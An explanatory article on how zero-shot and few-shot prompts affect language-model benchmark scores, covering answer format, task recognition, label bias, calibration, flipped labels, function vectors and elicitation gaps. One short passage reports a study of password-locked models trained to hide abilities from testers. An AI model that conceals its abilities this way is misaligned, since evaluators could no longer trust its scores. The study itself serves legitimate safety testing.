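# Zero-shot and few-shot prompting in language-model evaluation, and what each says about users and developers

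## What are zero-shot and few-shot scores?

Researchers test language models, the programs behind chat products such as ChatGPT, on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A model's score is usually the percentage of questions it gets right. The score depends partly on the prompt, which is all the text the tester sends to the model.

A zero-shot prompt states the task and the question without any solved examples. A few-shot prompt adds a handful of solved examples before the question, and a "5-shot" prompt has five. The same model can get very different scores on the same questions under the two kinds of prompt.

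### One question, two prompts

Here is a multiple-choice question as a zero-shot prompt:

```
Answer the question with the letter of the correct option.

Question: Which of these planets takes longest to orbit the Sun?
(A) Mars
(B) Neptune
(C) Saturn
(D) Venus
Answer:
```

And here is the same question as a 2-shot prompt:

```
Answer the question with the letter of the correct option.

Question: Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?
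(A) Oxygen
(B) Helium
(C) Carbon dioxide
(D) Argon
Answer: C

Question: How many sides does a hexagon have?
(A) Six
(B) Five
(C) Eight
(D) Seven
Answer: A

Question: Which of these planets takes longest to orbit the Sun?
(A) Mars
(B) Neptune
(C) Saturn
(D) Venus
Answer:
```

The instruction and the final question are the same in both prompts. The two solved questions in the second prompt don't mention planets, so they don't help with the astronomy, but they do show a pattern of four options, the word "Answer:", and then only a capital letter. A model that continues the pattern produces a single letter, which grading software can easily read. After the zero-shot prompt, the model might produce "B", or "Neptune", or a paragraph about the outer solar system, and the software then has to find the answer in that text, a step evaluators call answer extraction.

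A few-shot score means little unless the reader knows how many examples were in the prompt, because the number varies widely. Lambert's 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* gives two classic settings: five examples for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, and eight for GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths problems. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) used few-shot prompts with 100, 200 or 300 examples.

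Examples in a prompt do not train the model in the usual sense, because they leave its weights unchanged. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine what the model produces. Fine-tuning, which is further training on solved examples, changes them. The model processes examples in a prompt as part of its input, and they have no effect on a later prompt that omits them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) calls this "in-context learning", a term meant to leave open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

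### Base models, instruction-tuned models and reasoning models

How much the examples matter depends on what kind of model receives them.

A base model has been trained only to continue text. Given a bare question, it may well continue with another question, because many web pages are lists of questions. Examples make the test workable for a base model, since the natural continuation of two solved questions and an unsolved one is an answer. Lambert explains that this is why evaluation prompts for base models included examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) excluded base models from its experiments because in trial runs they often repeated themselves or ignored the instructions.

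Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Such a model answers "What is the capital of France?" directly and has less need for a prompt that sets up a pattern to continue.

Chain of thought means reasoning steps that a model writes before its final answer. A tester can prompt a model to write them by giving it solved examples that show the working. In one of Lambert's illustrations, a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. An ordinary solved example gives only the answer, 11, while a chain-of-thought example also shows the working (two cans make six balls, and five plus six is eleven). The model then tends to write out its working on the next problem too. Researchers soon found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" had much the same effect without any examples.

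Both zero-shot and few-shot prompts can include or omit an invitation to reason. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the zero-shot template is the question followed by "Answer:". The chain-of-thought template replaces "Answer:" with a sentence inviting step-by-step reasoning. The few-shot template keeps that sentence and adds worked examples before the question. Because the first and last templates differ in both examples and reasoning, comparing their two scores can't show which of these caused a difference.

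Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, even without an instruction to do so, and test prompts have changed as a result. The standard zero-shot prompt for SimpleBench, a set of 213 multiple-choice questions, includes an instruction to think step by step. The version for OpenAI's o-series reasoning models leaves that instruction out, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results.

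One comparison suggests that instruction-tuned models sometimes need examples and base models sometimes don't. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), the instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA3-70B and Kimi-K2 beat their base versions on GSM8K when the prompt contained worked examples, but fell behind them by 32.7% and 31.2% zero-shot. The base models were helped by a decoding method that searches possible outputs for ones that contain reasoning, so the comparison was not between the models alone.

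### The comparison in the GPT-3 paper

The habit of reporting the settings side by side goes back to the paper by Brown and colleagues that introduced GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI with 175 billion weights. They tested it on over two dozen datasets under three conditions. In the zero-shot condition, the model received only an instruction in plain language. In the one-shot condition, it also received one example. In the few-shot condition, it received as many examples as would fit in its context window, usually 10 to 100. The context window is the maximum length of text a model can process, and GPT-3's was 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

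For each test question, the researchers drew the examples at random from the task's training set. Where a dataset had separate development questions, they tried several numbers of examples on those and used the best number on the test questions. Their few-shot scores therefore reflect a small search for a good prompt.

The simplest way to compare the settings is the few-shot gap: the few-shot score minus the zero-shot score, for the same model on the same questions. On six of the tests, Brown and colleagues obtained these results for the full-size GPT-3:

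| Test | Task | Zero-shot (%) | One-shot (%) | Few-shot (%) | Examples in few-shot prompt | Few-shot gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Pick the best ending | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 20 | +0.4 |
| StoryCloze | Pick a story's last sentence | 83.2 | 84.7 | 87.7 | 70 | +4.5 |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia from memory | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 64 | +6.9 |
| LAMBADA | Supply a passage's last word | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 15 | +10.2 |
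| Natural Questions | Answer factual questions from memory | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 64 | +15.3 |
| WebQuestions | Answer factual questions from memory | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 64 | +27.1 |

On TriviaQA, each increase in the number of examples raised the score by a few points, as expected. On LAMBADA, one example lowered the score by 3.7 points, and fifteen raised it well above the zero-shot score. The one-shot and few-shot prompts also presented the passage as a fill-in-the-blank exercise, while the zero-shot prompt used a different format, so the drop is the joint effect of the example and the new format. Brown and colleagues guessed that models need several examples before they recognise the pattern. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* uses a cleaner design, in which the few-shot prompt differs from the zero-shot prompt only in its added examples.

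The few-shot gap can also be negative. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 125 million weights, scored 42.7% on LAMBADA zero-shot and 22.0% with fifteen examples, a gap of −20.7 points. The largest model gained ten points on the same test. Across most tasks the gap tended to grow with model size, which Brown and colleagues took as a hint that larger models are better at in-context learning.

Those were base models from 2020, and the trend does not hold for every later model. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, scored 83.8% zero-shot and at most 74.2% with hand-written chain-of-thought examples, a drop of at least 9.6 points.

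### The few-shot gap and the elicitation gap

A zero-shot score may show what a model does when prompted casually, but it is wrong, or at least unsafe, to assume that a few-shot score shows what the model can really do.

Elicitation means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out what a model can do. Putting examples in the prompt is one of many techniques. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities, and its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists others: giving the model a command line or internet access, generating many answers and keeping the best, running the model inside a program that has it revise its work, or having several copies criticise each other. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would have.

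The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on a test and the score it could reach with better elicitation. Suppose a model scores 60% zero-shot and 68% 5-shot, and a team with good tools and a few weeks of work raises its score on the same questions to 85%. The few-shot gap is 8 points, while the measured elicitation gap is 25 points for the zero-shot test and 17 points for the 5-shot test. Computing the few-shot gap takes only two runs. The elicitation gap is harder to measure because nobody observes the best possible score, only the best reached so far, so a measured elicitation gap is a minimum.

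A model's score on a plain test can be far below what it can achieve with more support. Lambert cites an extreme case from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. In one of its environments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% inside a hand-crafted harness, the surrounding program that supplies prompts and tools and manages what the model sees. This result comes from one environment and a harness built by hand, so it is weak evidence about the average task.

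*The Elicitation Game* offers more controlled evidence. The researchers trained models to reveal certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, so they knew which abilities were hidden. They then tried to bring those abilities out without the password. Fine-tuning worked best, and few-shot prompting worked only "okay".

A shortfall can also come from the chat format. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares two measures of a chat model's grasp of grammar: the probabilities it assigns to sentences, and its answers to questions about them. In the best-resourced languages, the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, had most of the grammar but could not express it in conversation, and its answers were 47.3 percentage points less accurate than its probabilities. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the gap was 7.0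 points.

A score by itself describes a model in one testing configuration. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) makes this point about the academic literature on AI in general. Not every evaluator wants the highest score. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network in which nine countries and the European Union develop shared testing methods, calls for elicitation to the level the test's purpose requires. If the purpose is to learn how a model typically performs in practice, the 85% in the example above may be irrelevant.

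### User-facing and developer-facing capability

Typical performance depends on who is using the model, so two more terms are useful. Both are defined by who writes the prompt and how much testing it gets.

User-facing capability is what people get from a model when they type requests into a chat product without designing or testing a prompt. Someone who wants a recipe, for example, writes one sentence, reads the reply and perhaps tries again. Developer-facing capability is what someone building software on a model can get from it after designing and testing a prompt. A developer whose program sorts customer complaints will send the same prompt thousands of times, so spending an afternoon improving it is worthwhile.

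*Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts in software code, found that 64% consisted of two messages, nearly always a system message and a user message. The researchers infer that developers mostly use the system message for fixed configuration and the user message for changing input. Whatever a person types into a product built this way, they are also using a prompt that a developer wrote.

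People often use zero-shot scores to represent users and few-shot scores to represent developers. This is somewhat plausible, since hardly anyone types five solved examples before asking for a recipe, while a developer has the time and a reason to collect examples. OpenAI endorsed the zero-shot half of this view in *simple evals*, its public library of test code, where it describes few-shot prompts as a leftover from testing base models and prefers zero-shot chain-of-thought prompts as "a better reflection of the models' performance in realistic usage."

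In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues ordered their settings by how much task-specific data each one needs and compared them with how people do tasks. They wrote that zero-shot is sometimes closest to how humans perform a task and sometimes "unfairly hard", since even a person asked for a table of 200-metre world records might not know which columns to include. One-shot resembles the way employers brief workers on crowdsourcing sites, with an instruction and one example.

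The shorthand is a claim about how people behave, added later to a distinction about prompts. Only evidence about real prompts and real results can settle it. The part about developers already looks doubtful, because *Do Prompt Patterns Affect Code Quality?* (2025) classed 10,034 of 12,045 prompts that developers sent to ChatGPT as plain zero-shot and 576 as plain few-shot.

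## Why do examples in the prompt change the score?

Examples can change a score in four ways. They show what form the answer should take, so that grading software can read it. They make clear which task the tester means. They push the model towards some answers and away from others, whatever the question. And they can supply a rule that the model did not have before. Several of these effects usually occur together, and researchers can't tell them apart from the score alone, so they have built prompts with random or deliberately wrong labels to remove one effect at a time.

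### Examples show the answer format

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. The grading software marks 120 of its zero-shot answers correct (60%) and 150 of its few-shot answers correct (75%). With a few-shot gap of 15 points, the examples appear to have made the model better at the subject.

Then somebody reads the 80 zero-shot answers that the software marked wrong. In 30 of them the software had found no answer at all, and 24 of those 30 were right. Regraded, the zero-shot score is 144 out of 200, or 72%, so 12 of the 15 points were format. (This assumes that the software could read every few-shot answer. If it couldn't, those need regrading too.)

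The remaining three points equal a net gain of six questions. If the examples turned 16 wrong answers into right ones and 10 right answers into wrong ones, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, did this kind of accounting for nine classification datasets and four instruction-tuned models of the time, including versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They sorted the answers into three groups:

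- answers outside the permitted set, such as "neutral" when the only options are positive and negative
- answers that give a permitted label in wording the software doesn't recognise
- answers the software can read

Adding five random examples to the prompt made almost all the unreadable answers readable, which accounted for a large part of the improvement. Among answers that were readable both with and without the examples, about as many changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

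Their method probably overstates a little how much of the change in score comes from format. It attributes the improvement to format whenever an unreadable answer becomes readable and correct, even if the unreadable answer was wrong. Regrading the answers by hand, as in the example above, avoids this.

A tester may not need examples to set the answer format. When Long and colleagues listed the permitted labels in the instruction instead, average scores were similar to those with examples. More recently, *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) tested models that take sound as input. It shuffled the labels so that each audio clip in the prompt carried another clip's label, and the models kept to the required format as often as before.

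### Examples identify the task

Without examples, a model can give a readable answer to the wrong task. After "Marie Curie was", it might reasonably continue with a nationality, a profession or a date of birth. Two solved examples that give nationalities make clear that the answer should be a nationality.

Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that examples mostly serve as "task location", meaning that they point the model to a task it learned in training. They used translation as their test case because ten translated sentences can't teach anyone French, so whatever French the model uses must already be in its weights.

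They scored French-to-English translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. With prompts in the style of the GPT-3 paper, the GPT-3 model Curie scored 18.7 zero-shot and 27.9 with ten examples. They then tried a plainer prompt, with "French:" before the source sentence and "English:" after it. With this prompt, Curie scored 33.3 zero-shot and 33.4 with ten examples, so the examples added almost nothing once the prompt made the task clear.

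The result was less clear for a smaller model, Babbage. The plain prompt scored 23.5 zero-shot, below the 25.1 that the original style reached with ten examples, but a different zero-shot prompt that mentioned a masterful translator scored 26.5. These results also come from a single dataset, and the original GPT-3 paper had reported higher scores for both models with 64 examples, a test that Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat. They showed that a poor zero-shot prompt can account for much of a few-shot gap, though perhaps not all of it.

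Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They assume that every document in the training text has a hidden "concept", such as being a short biography, that governs what tends to follow what. A model that predicts text well must in effect infer the concept from the words so far. With a finite list of concepts, the prediction is:

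```
p(output | prompt) = sum over all concepts of
                     p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)
```

The model predicts what would come next under each concept and weights each prediction by how probable that concept is given the prompt. (The original formula uses an integral because concepts can vary continuously.) Examples in the prompt change these weights.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are two concepts, "state the nationality" and "state something else", and that the words "Marie Curie was" alone give nationality a probability of 30%. Suppose also that the example "Albert Einstein was German" is ten times as probable under the nationality concept as under the other. By Bayes' rule, this example raises the probability of nationality from 30% to 81%. A second, equally strong example, "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", raises it to 98%.

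Now suppose the model continues with "Polish" 90% of the time under the nationality concept and 5% of the time under the other. The probability of "Polish" is then about 31% with no examples, 74% with one and 88% with two. The examples only made it more probable that the task was to state Marie Curie's nationality, and did not change the model's information about her.

After *n* examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is exp(*n* × *r*), where *r* is the average log ratio of the probabilities that the wrong and right concepts assign to each example. If *r* is negative, the wrong concept's relative weight shrinks exponentially. But few-shot prompts differ from ordinary text. Hardly any document goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and each such join between examples adds noise. Xie and colleagues proved that predictions approach the best possible accuracy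 as examples accumulate, if the information in each example outweighs the noise from the joins.

The proof covers an idealised model trained on text from hidden Markov models, which are simple random text generators. To test it, the researchers trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The networks failed to learn from the examples when the training text contained only one concept, or when the prompts came from concepts absent from the training text.

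That last failure follows from the formula. If a concept starts with a probability of zero, multiplying by evidence leaves it at zero, so examples can select a known task but can't create a new one. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) accepts this limit for a task treated as a single unit, but points out that a model may be able to carry out an unfamiliar task as a series of familiar ones.

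### Examples shift the model's bias towards certain answers

A model can also favour an answer regardless of the question. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found three such biases in GPT-3.

**Majority label bias** is a model's tendency to predict labels that are common among the examples. When adding a single example lowered the score, it was often because the model repeated that example's label.

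**Recency bias** is a model's tendency to favour labels near the end of the prompt. When the examples were three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. This helps explain why the order of the examples affects the score.

**Common token bias** makes a model favour words that were common in its training text, even when the prompt has no examples. On DBPedia, a test with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist" with zero-shot prompting.

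To correct for all three, the researchers replaced the test question with text that has no content, such as "N/A", and recorded the model's probabilities. With one negative and one positive review in the prompt, the model gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive, whereas an unbiased model would give 50%. The correction, called contextual calibration, divides each label's probability for a real question by its probability for "N/A" and picks the label with the largest result.

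Suppose a lukewarm review gets 58% positive and 42% negative. Uncorrected, the answer is positive. Dividing by the percentages for empty text gives 58 / 61.8 = 0.94 for positive and 42 / 38.2 = 1.10 for negative, so the corrected answer is negative. The model rated this review less positive than empty text, but its bias toward positive kept the uncorrected answer positive.

Calibration makes it possible to see how much of a few-shot gap is bias. These are the scores that Zhao and colleagues reported for the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on six classification tests, with the gaps worked out from them:

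| Test | Zero-shot (%) | 4-shot (%) | Gap (points) | Calibrated zero-shot (%) | Calibrated 4-shot (%) | Calibrated gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia (topic) | 22.0 | 84.6 | +62.6 | 59.7 | 86.9 | +27.2 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 71.6 | 93.6 | +22.0 | 75.8 | 94.3 | +18.5 |
| AGNews (news topic) | 43.9 | 61.0 | +17.1 | 73.9 | 85.9 | +12.0 |
| CB (does one text imply another?) | 30.4 | 45.2 | +14.8 | 48.2 | 60.7 | +12.5 |
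| TREC (type of question) | 47.4 | 60.2 | +12.8 | 57.4 | 69.7 | +12.3 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 57.8 | 58.7 | +0.9 | 57.8 | 60.4 | +2.6 |

On DBPedia, dividing by the "N/A" probabilities removes more than half of the gap without any examples, so much of the four examples' effect came from cancelling a bias toward common words. On TREC, the gap hardly changes, so bias explains little of it.

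For the 2.7-billion-weight model, calibration increased the gap between few-shot and zero-shot scores on all six tests. On AGNews, it went from −1.4 to +7.9 points. The examples had probably introduced biases of their own, which hid some of their benefit. On five of the six tests, this model's calibrated zero-shot score was higher than its uncalibrated 4-shot score.

Calibration doesn't always work. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) gave models descriptions of dogs labeled "cat", then tested them on new descriptions of dogs. When the number of mislabeled examples rose from seven to eight, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, fell from 42% to 0%. When all the examples in a prompt had the same label, calibration still left an error of 40 percentage points. Calibration also needs the model's probabilities for each label, so it suits tests with one-word answers better than tests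 where a model reasons at length first.

### Can examples teach a new rule?

So far, examples have helped the model use what it already had. The name "few-shot learning" suggests something more, that the model works out from the examples how inputs relate to outputs. Researchers test this by tampering with the labels. In a task that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, the main variants are:

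| Labels in the examples | Label on a glowing review | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "positive" | A high score could come from any of the four effects |
| Random | "positive" or "negative", by chance | A high score can't come from the pairing of reviews and labels |
| Flipped | "negative" | Accuracy below 50%, marked against the true labels, means the model followed the examples |
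| Abstract | "1", or a nonsense word | A high score means the model picked up the pairing from the examples |

The best-known result comes from replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this with six models on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Prompts with random labels still did much better than prompts without examples.

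Scores fell further when the researchers replaced the example inputs with random sentences from an unrelated source, with most set-ups losing 3 to 16 points. When they replaced the labels with random English words, models that had to produce the label themselves lost 5 to 16 points. Giving examples without labels worked about as well as giving no examples, or worse. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) found the same in detecting illicit advertising, where a Mistral model did worse with 32 unlabelled examples than zero-shot.

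Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly convey the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format. They also concluded that a model's zero-shot ability may be much greater than its zero-shot score suggests, since examples with nonsense labels produce most of the few-shot performance.

Some individual results differ from their averages. On a dataset of financial news, random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, by nearly 14 points. Random labels are also a flawed test of whether a model can learn from labels. In a task with two possible labels, about half of the random ones are correct by chance, and together they follow no rule that a model could learn. Even a model able to learn from labels might therefore fall back on what it learned in training.

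Flipped labels do contain a rule. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested them in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, using 16 examples per label. Small models mostly kept giving the true labels. Large models followed the examples. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped. Guessing would get about 50% on two-way questions, so the model must have followed the flipped rule fairly consistently.

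Instruction tuning made models less likely to follow flipped labels. With all labels flipped, the accuracy of Google's base model PaLM dropped as low as 31%, while its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell clearly below chance. But Flan-PaLM was better than PaLM at learning nonsense labels such as "foo" and "bar". Wei and colleagues inferred that instruction tuning somewhat improves models' ability to learn from examples, but increases their reliance on the labels' ordinary meanings even more.

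In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) call the two abilities task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the examples and applies what it learned about that task in training. In task learning, it picks up a new pairing of inputs and labels from the examples. The researchers measured recognition with random labels and learning with abstract labels, on 16 datasets and three families of base models.

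Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, showed task recognition, beating chance by around 10 points with eight randomly labelled examples. Larger models and more examples did not improve this much. Task learning, however, improved with both model size and the number of examples. Small models gained little from additional examples, but with 16 of them the largest GPT-3 did as well with abstract labels as with proper ones.

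This largely reconciles the other two studies. Min and colleagues worked mostly with models of up to 13 billion weights, which rely mainly on recognising the task and lose little accuracy when labels are wrong. Correct labels matter more in larger models given more examples. The results also show that learning a rule is easier than overriding one. The largest GPT-3 learned abstract labels well in the experiments of Pan and colleagues, but in those of Wei and colleagues, flipped labels lowered its accuracy only to chance, not below.

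All these models are old now. More recent experiments mostly support the distinction but make it less neat:

- Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion weights on flipped labels. The rate at which they correctly applied the flipped meanings was exactly zero, so newer small models have the same limitation as older ones.
- *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used images that contradict what models met in training. With 16 examples, the correct answers to questions about colours and counting became far more probable, while the probabilities for ordinary images barely changed.
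- *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) described a network of points in the prompt by listing random walks through it, then asked questions about the network. Random answers in the examples lowered performance substantially.

The network experiment suggests a limit to the finding about random labels. A model trained on thousands of film reviews can judge a new one without help. Its training didn't include this particular network or the way the questions refer to it, so it has less relevant knowledge to use when the examples are wrong.

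*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing work that someone might want done. Models sorted political texts into categories defined in a researcher's codebook. One dataset had 12 categories of political violence in Pakistan. With the codebook alone, a Mistral model with 7 billion weights scored 0.548 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. When the researchers added the 20 labelled reports most similar to the one being classified, the model scored 0.774.

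They then replaced the language model with a simple program that copied the most common label among the same similar reports. On the two tasks where examples had substantially improved the score, the program achieved 74% to 93% of that improvement. Much of the information was therefore in the examples, and a model needed to do little more than copy it. Examples chosen at random lowered the score in all 12 comparisons.

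Swapping the labels on these examples also redirected the models' answers. That seems to conflict with Krishna Kumar's result of zero, because the Mistral model is small. But the swaps were between neighbouring categories such as "protest" and "rally", which are easier to confuse than positive and negative, and the examples closely resembled the text in question.

### A task inside the model

If examples often just identify a task, the model should contain some trace of the task that is separate from the examples. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues looked for such a trace using simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital.

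"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" ran each model on prompts with correct examples and recorded the output of its attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. It then ran the model on prompts whose example answers had been shuffled, and restored the recorded output of one head at a time to find which heads made the correct answer more probable. In GPT-J, it kept the ten most influential heads and added their average outputs together to get a single list of numbers, called a function vector.

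Finally, they added the vector to the model's internal state while it processed a prompt without examples. Averaged over six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the 70-billion-weight Llama 2. These figures count only questions that the model had answered correctly with ten examples, so they measure how much of the few-shot performance the vector restores rather than how good the model is at the task. A vector for opposites worked even in the middle of ordinary sentences.

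The vector contains no example answers for the model to copy, so the ability to produce the opposite of an unseen word must come from the weights. The same experiment shows that correct pairings can matter for a familiar task. GPT-J got only 39.1% of these questions right when the answers in the examples were shuffled. Randomly paired words don't show that the task is to find opposites, whereas the labels "positive" and "negative" are enough on their own to identify a task.

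Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found much the same with a different method. Replacing the examples with one vector kept 80% to 90% of the few-shot accuracy, compared with 10% to 20% when the model had neither the examples nor the vector. Their tasks all had single-token answers, and they cautioned that harder tasks may need more than one vector. But *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) later reported that models represent a task differently when it stands alone and when it is part of something larger.

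### Which effects count as elicitation?

Fixing the format clearly counts as elicitation, since the 24 unreadable answers in the worked example were right before anyone added examples. Identifying the task is also elicitation, because ten translated sentences show the model what the task is, but its knowledge of French was already in its weights. In both cases the examples supply information about what the tester wants, and a better instruction could often supply it too.

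Correcting a bias is also elicitation. The string "N/A" can't teach a model anything about film reviews, so any accuracy that calibration adds comes from ability the model already had. Examples in the prompt can also reveal that ability if they happen to cancel a bias, or hide it if they create one.

Teaching a rule is different. Imagine a company that sends complaints to desk 1 or desk 2 by a policy it has never published. No model could apply that policy zero-shot, however capable it was, and a high few-shot score would describe the model together with the company's data. It would be wrong to call the whole few-shot gap an elicitation gap here, because part of it is information that the model lacked. (The ability to pick up a rule from examples is itself something a model has or lacks, and few-shot tests are a good way to measure it.)

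The distinction between recognizing a task and learning one isn't always clear. When a model learns to write "1" for positive reviews, it still relies on its training to judge which reviews are positive, and only the label is new. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call task learning might be an advanced kind of recognition.

A tester can still learn a lot from a few more runs. In the worked example, a three-point difference remained after regrading. If it disappears when a clearer instruction replaces the examples, the examples were probably identifying the task. If it disappears under calibration, the cause was bias. If it remains when the examples have random labels, the model wasn't learning a rule from those labels. But the difference is only six questions, so the tester would need a longer test to draw a firm conclusion from any of these runs.

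## When does a zero-shot test understate what a model can do?

A zero-shot score understates what a model can do if it would get more questions right with a better prompt. Adding solved examples to the prompt is an easy way to find out. If the score rises, the tester still has to check that the examples caused the rise.

### A 48-point gap on school mathematics

*LogicDiff* (Aman, 2026) reports results for LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on the 1,319 grade-school maths problems in the GSM8K test. The model solved 22.0% of them zero-shot and 70.0% with eight worked examples in the prompt.

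Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time. LLaDA, a diffusion language model, instead starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, beginning with those it is most confident about. Aman builds on an argument by Ni and colleagues that this order harms reasoning. Numbers tend to be filled in early and words such as "therefore" and "because" last, so the model may fill in a figure before it has written the reasoning that should produce it.

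LogicDiff changes the order without retraining the model. A small added classifier guesses whether each blank belongs to a premise, a connecting word, a derived step or a conclusion, and the model then fills the blanks in roughly that order. The method helped enormously zero-shot and not at all with eight examples:

| GSM8K accuracy | Zero-shot (%) | 8-shot (%) | Few-shot gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
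| Usual order | 22.0 | 70.0 | +48.0 |
| LogicDiff order | 60.7 | 70.0 | +9.3 |
| Gain from LogicDiff (points) | +38.7 | 0.0 | |

Judging by the zero-shot test alone, LogicDiff nearly triples the model's score. According to Aman, imposing an order from outside adds nothing when the prompt includes worked examples, because they already show the model how a solution proceeds.

The examples may not explain the whole gap, because the token limit also changed. The model had 256 tokens for each zero-shot answer and 512 for each 8-shot answer, and a solution that reaches the limit before giving the final figure counts as wrong. A zero-shot run with 512 tokens would separate the two causes, but *LogicDiff* doesn't include one.

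LogicDiff reached 60.7% with a 256-token limit, so most of the problems have solutions that fit within it. The shorter limit is unlikely to explain most of the gap, though it could explain some.

With eight examples, the model also solved 29 of 30 problems that Aman had picked from its zero-shot failures. Those 30 were probably easier than the typical failure, because a model that goes from 22% to 70% and still solves every problem it solved before solves only about 62% of the problems it used to fail.

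The size of the gap is also uncertain, since another table in the same paper puts the 8-shot score at about 78%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, the model scored 23.6% zero-shot and about 27% with eight examples, a much smaller gap. Perhaps the examples mostly fix how the model sets out a solution, which helps less when the model can't do the mathematics.

### Smaller models often gain more

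*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared two more conventional models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025) and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, on five tests in which the model labels a short text. Each model took the tests zero-shot and with four examples. The prompt either asked for the label directly or added "Let's think step by step."

Each cell below gives the zero-shot accuracy, the 4-shot accuracy and the gap in points (calculated before rounding):

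| Test | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-5.2, step by step | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 87.8 → 88.6 (+0.8) | 86.5 → 88.2 (+1.7) | 78.5 → 86.0 (+7.5) | 84.1 → 85.0 (+0.9) |
| Type of question | 93.0 → 93.6 (+0.6) | 92.6 → 93.6 (+1.0) | 80.2 → 77.2 (−3.0) | 78.9 → 87.0 (+8.1) |
| Film reviews | 94.5 → 96.0 (+1.5) | 95.2 → 96.2 (+1.0) | 92.1 → 93.8 (+1.7) | 90.6 → 92.8 (+2.1) |
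| Irony in tweets | 85.4 → 86.7 (+1.4) | 85.5 → 89.0 (+3.6) | 49.1 → 61.7 (+12.6) | 66.5 → 78.2 (+11.7) |
| Sarcasm in tweets | 82.8 → 83.9 (+1.1) | 82.9 → 86.0 (+3.1) | 32.1 → 43.9 (+11.9) | 58.6 → 72.2 (+13.6) |

GPT-5.2 improved in all ten comparisons, mostly by one to three points. Qwen3-8B gained more than ten points in four of them and lost three points in one. GPT-5.2 had less room to improve, since a model at 93% can gain at most seven points, but that explains only part of the difference. On sarcasm, GPT-5.2 could have gained 17 points but gained only one with the direct prompt.

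Qwen3-8B scored 32.1% on sarcasm, well below the 50% expected from random guessing between two answers. A score that low suggests that the model leans heavily towards one answer, a bias that examples can reduce. But asking the model to think step by step raised its zero-shot score by 26.5 points, more than the 11.9 points that four examples added.

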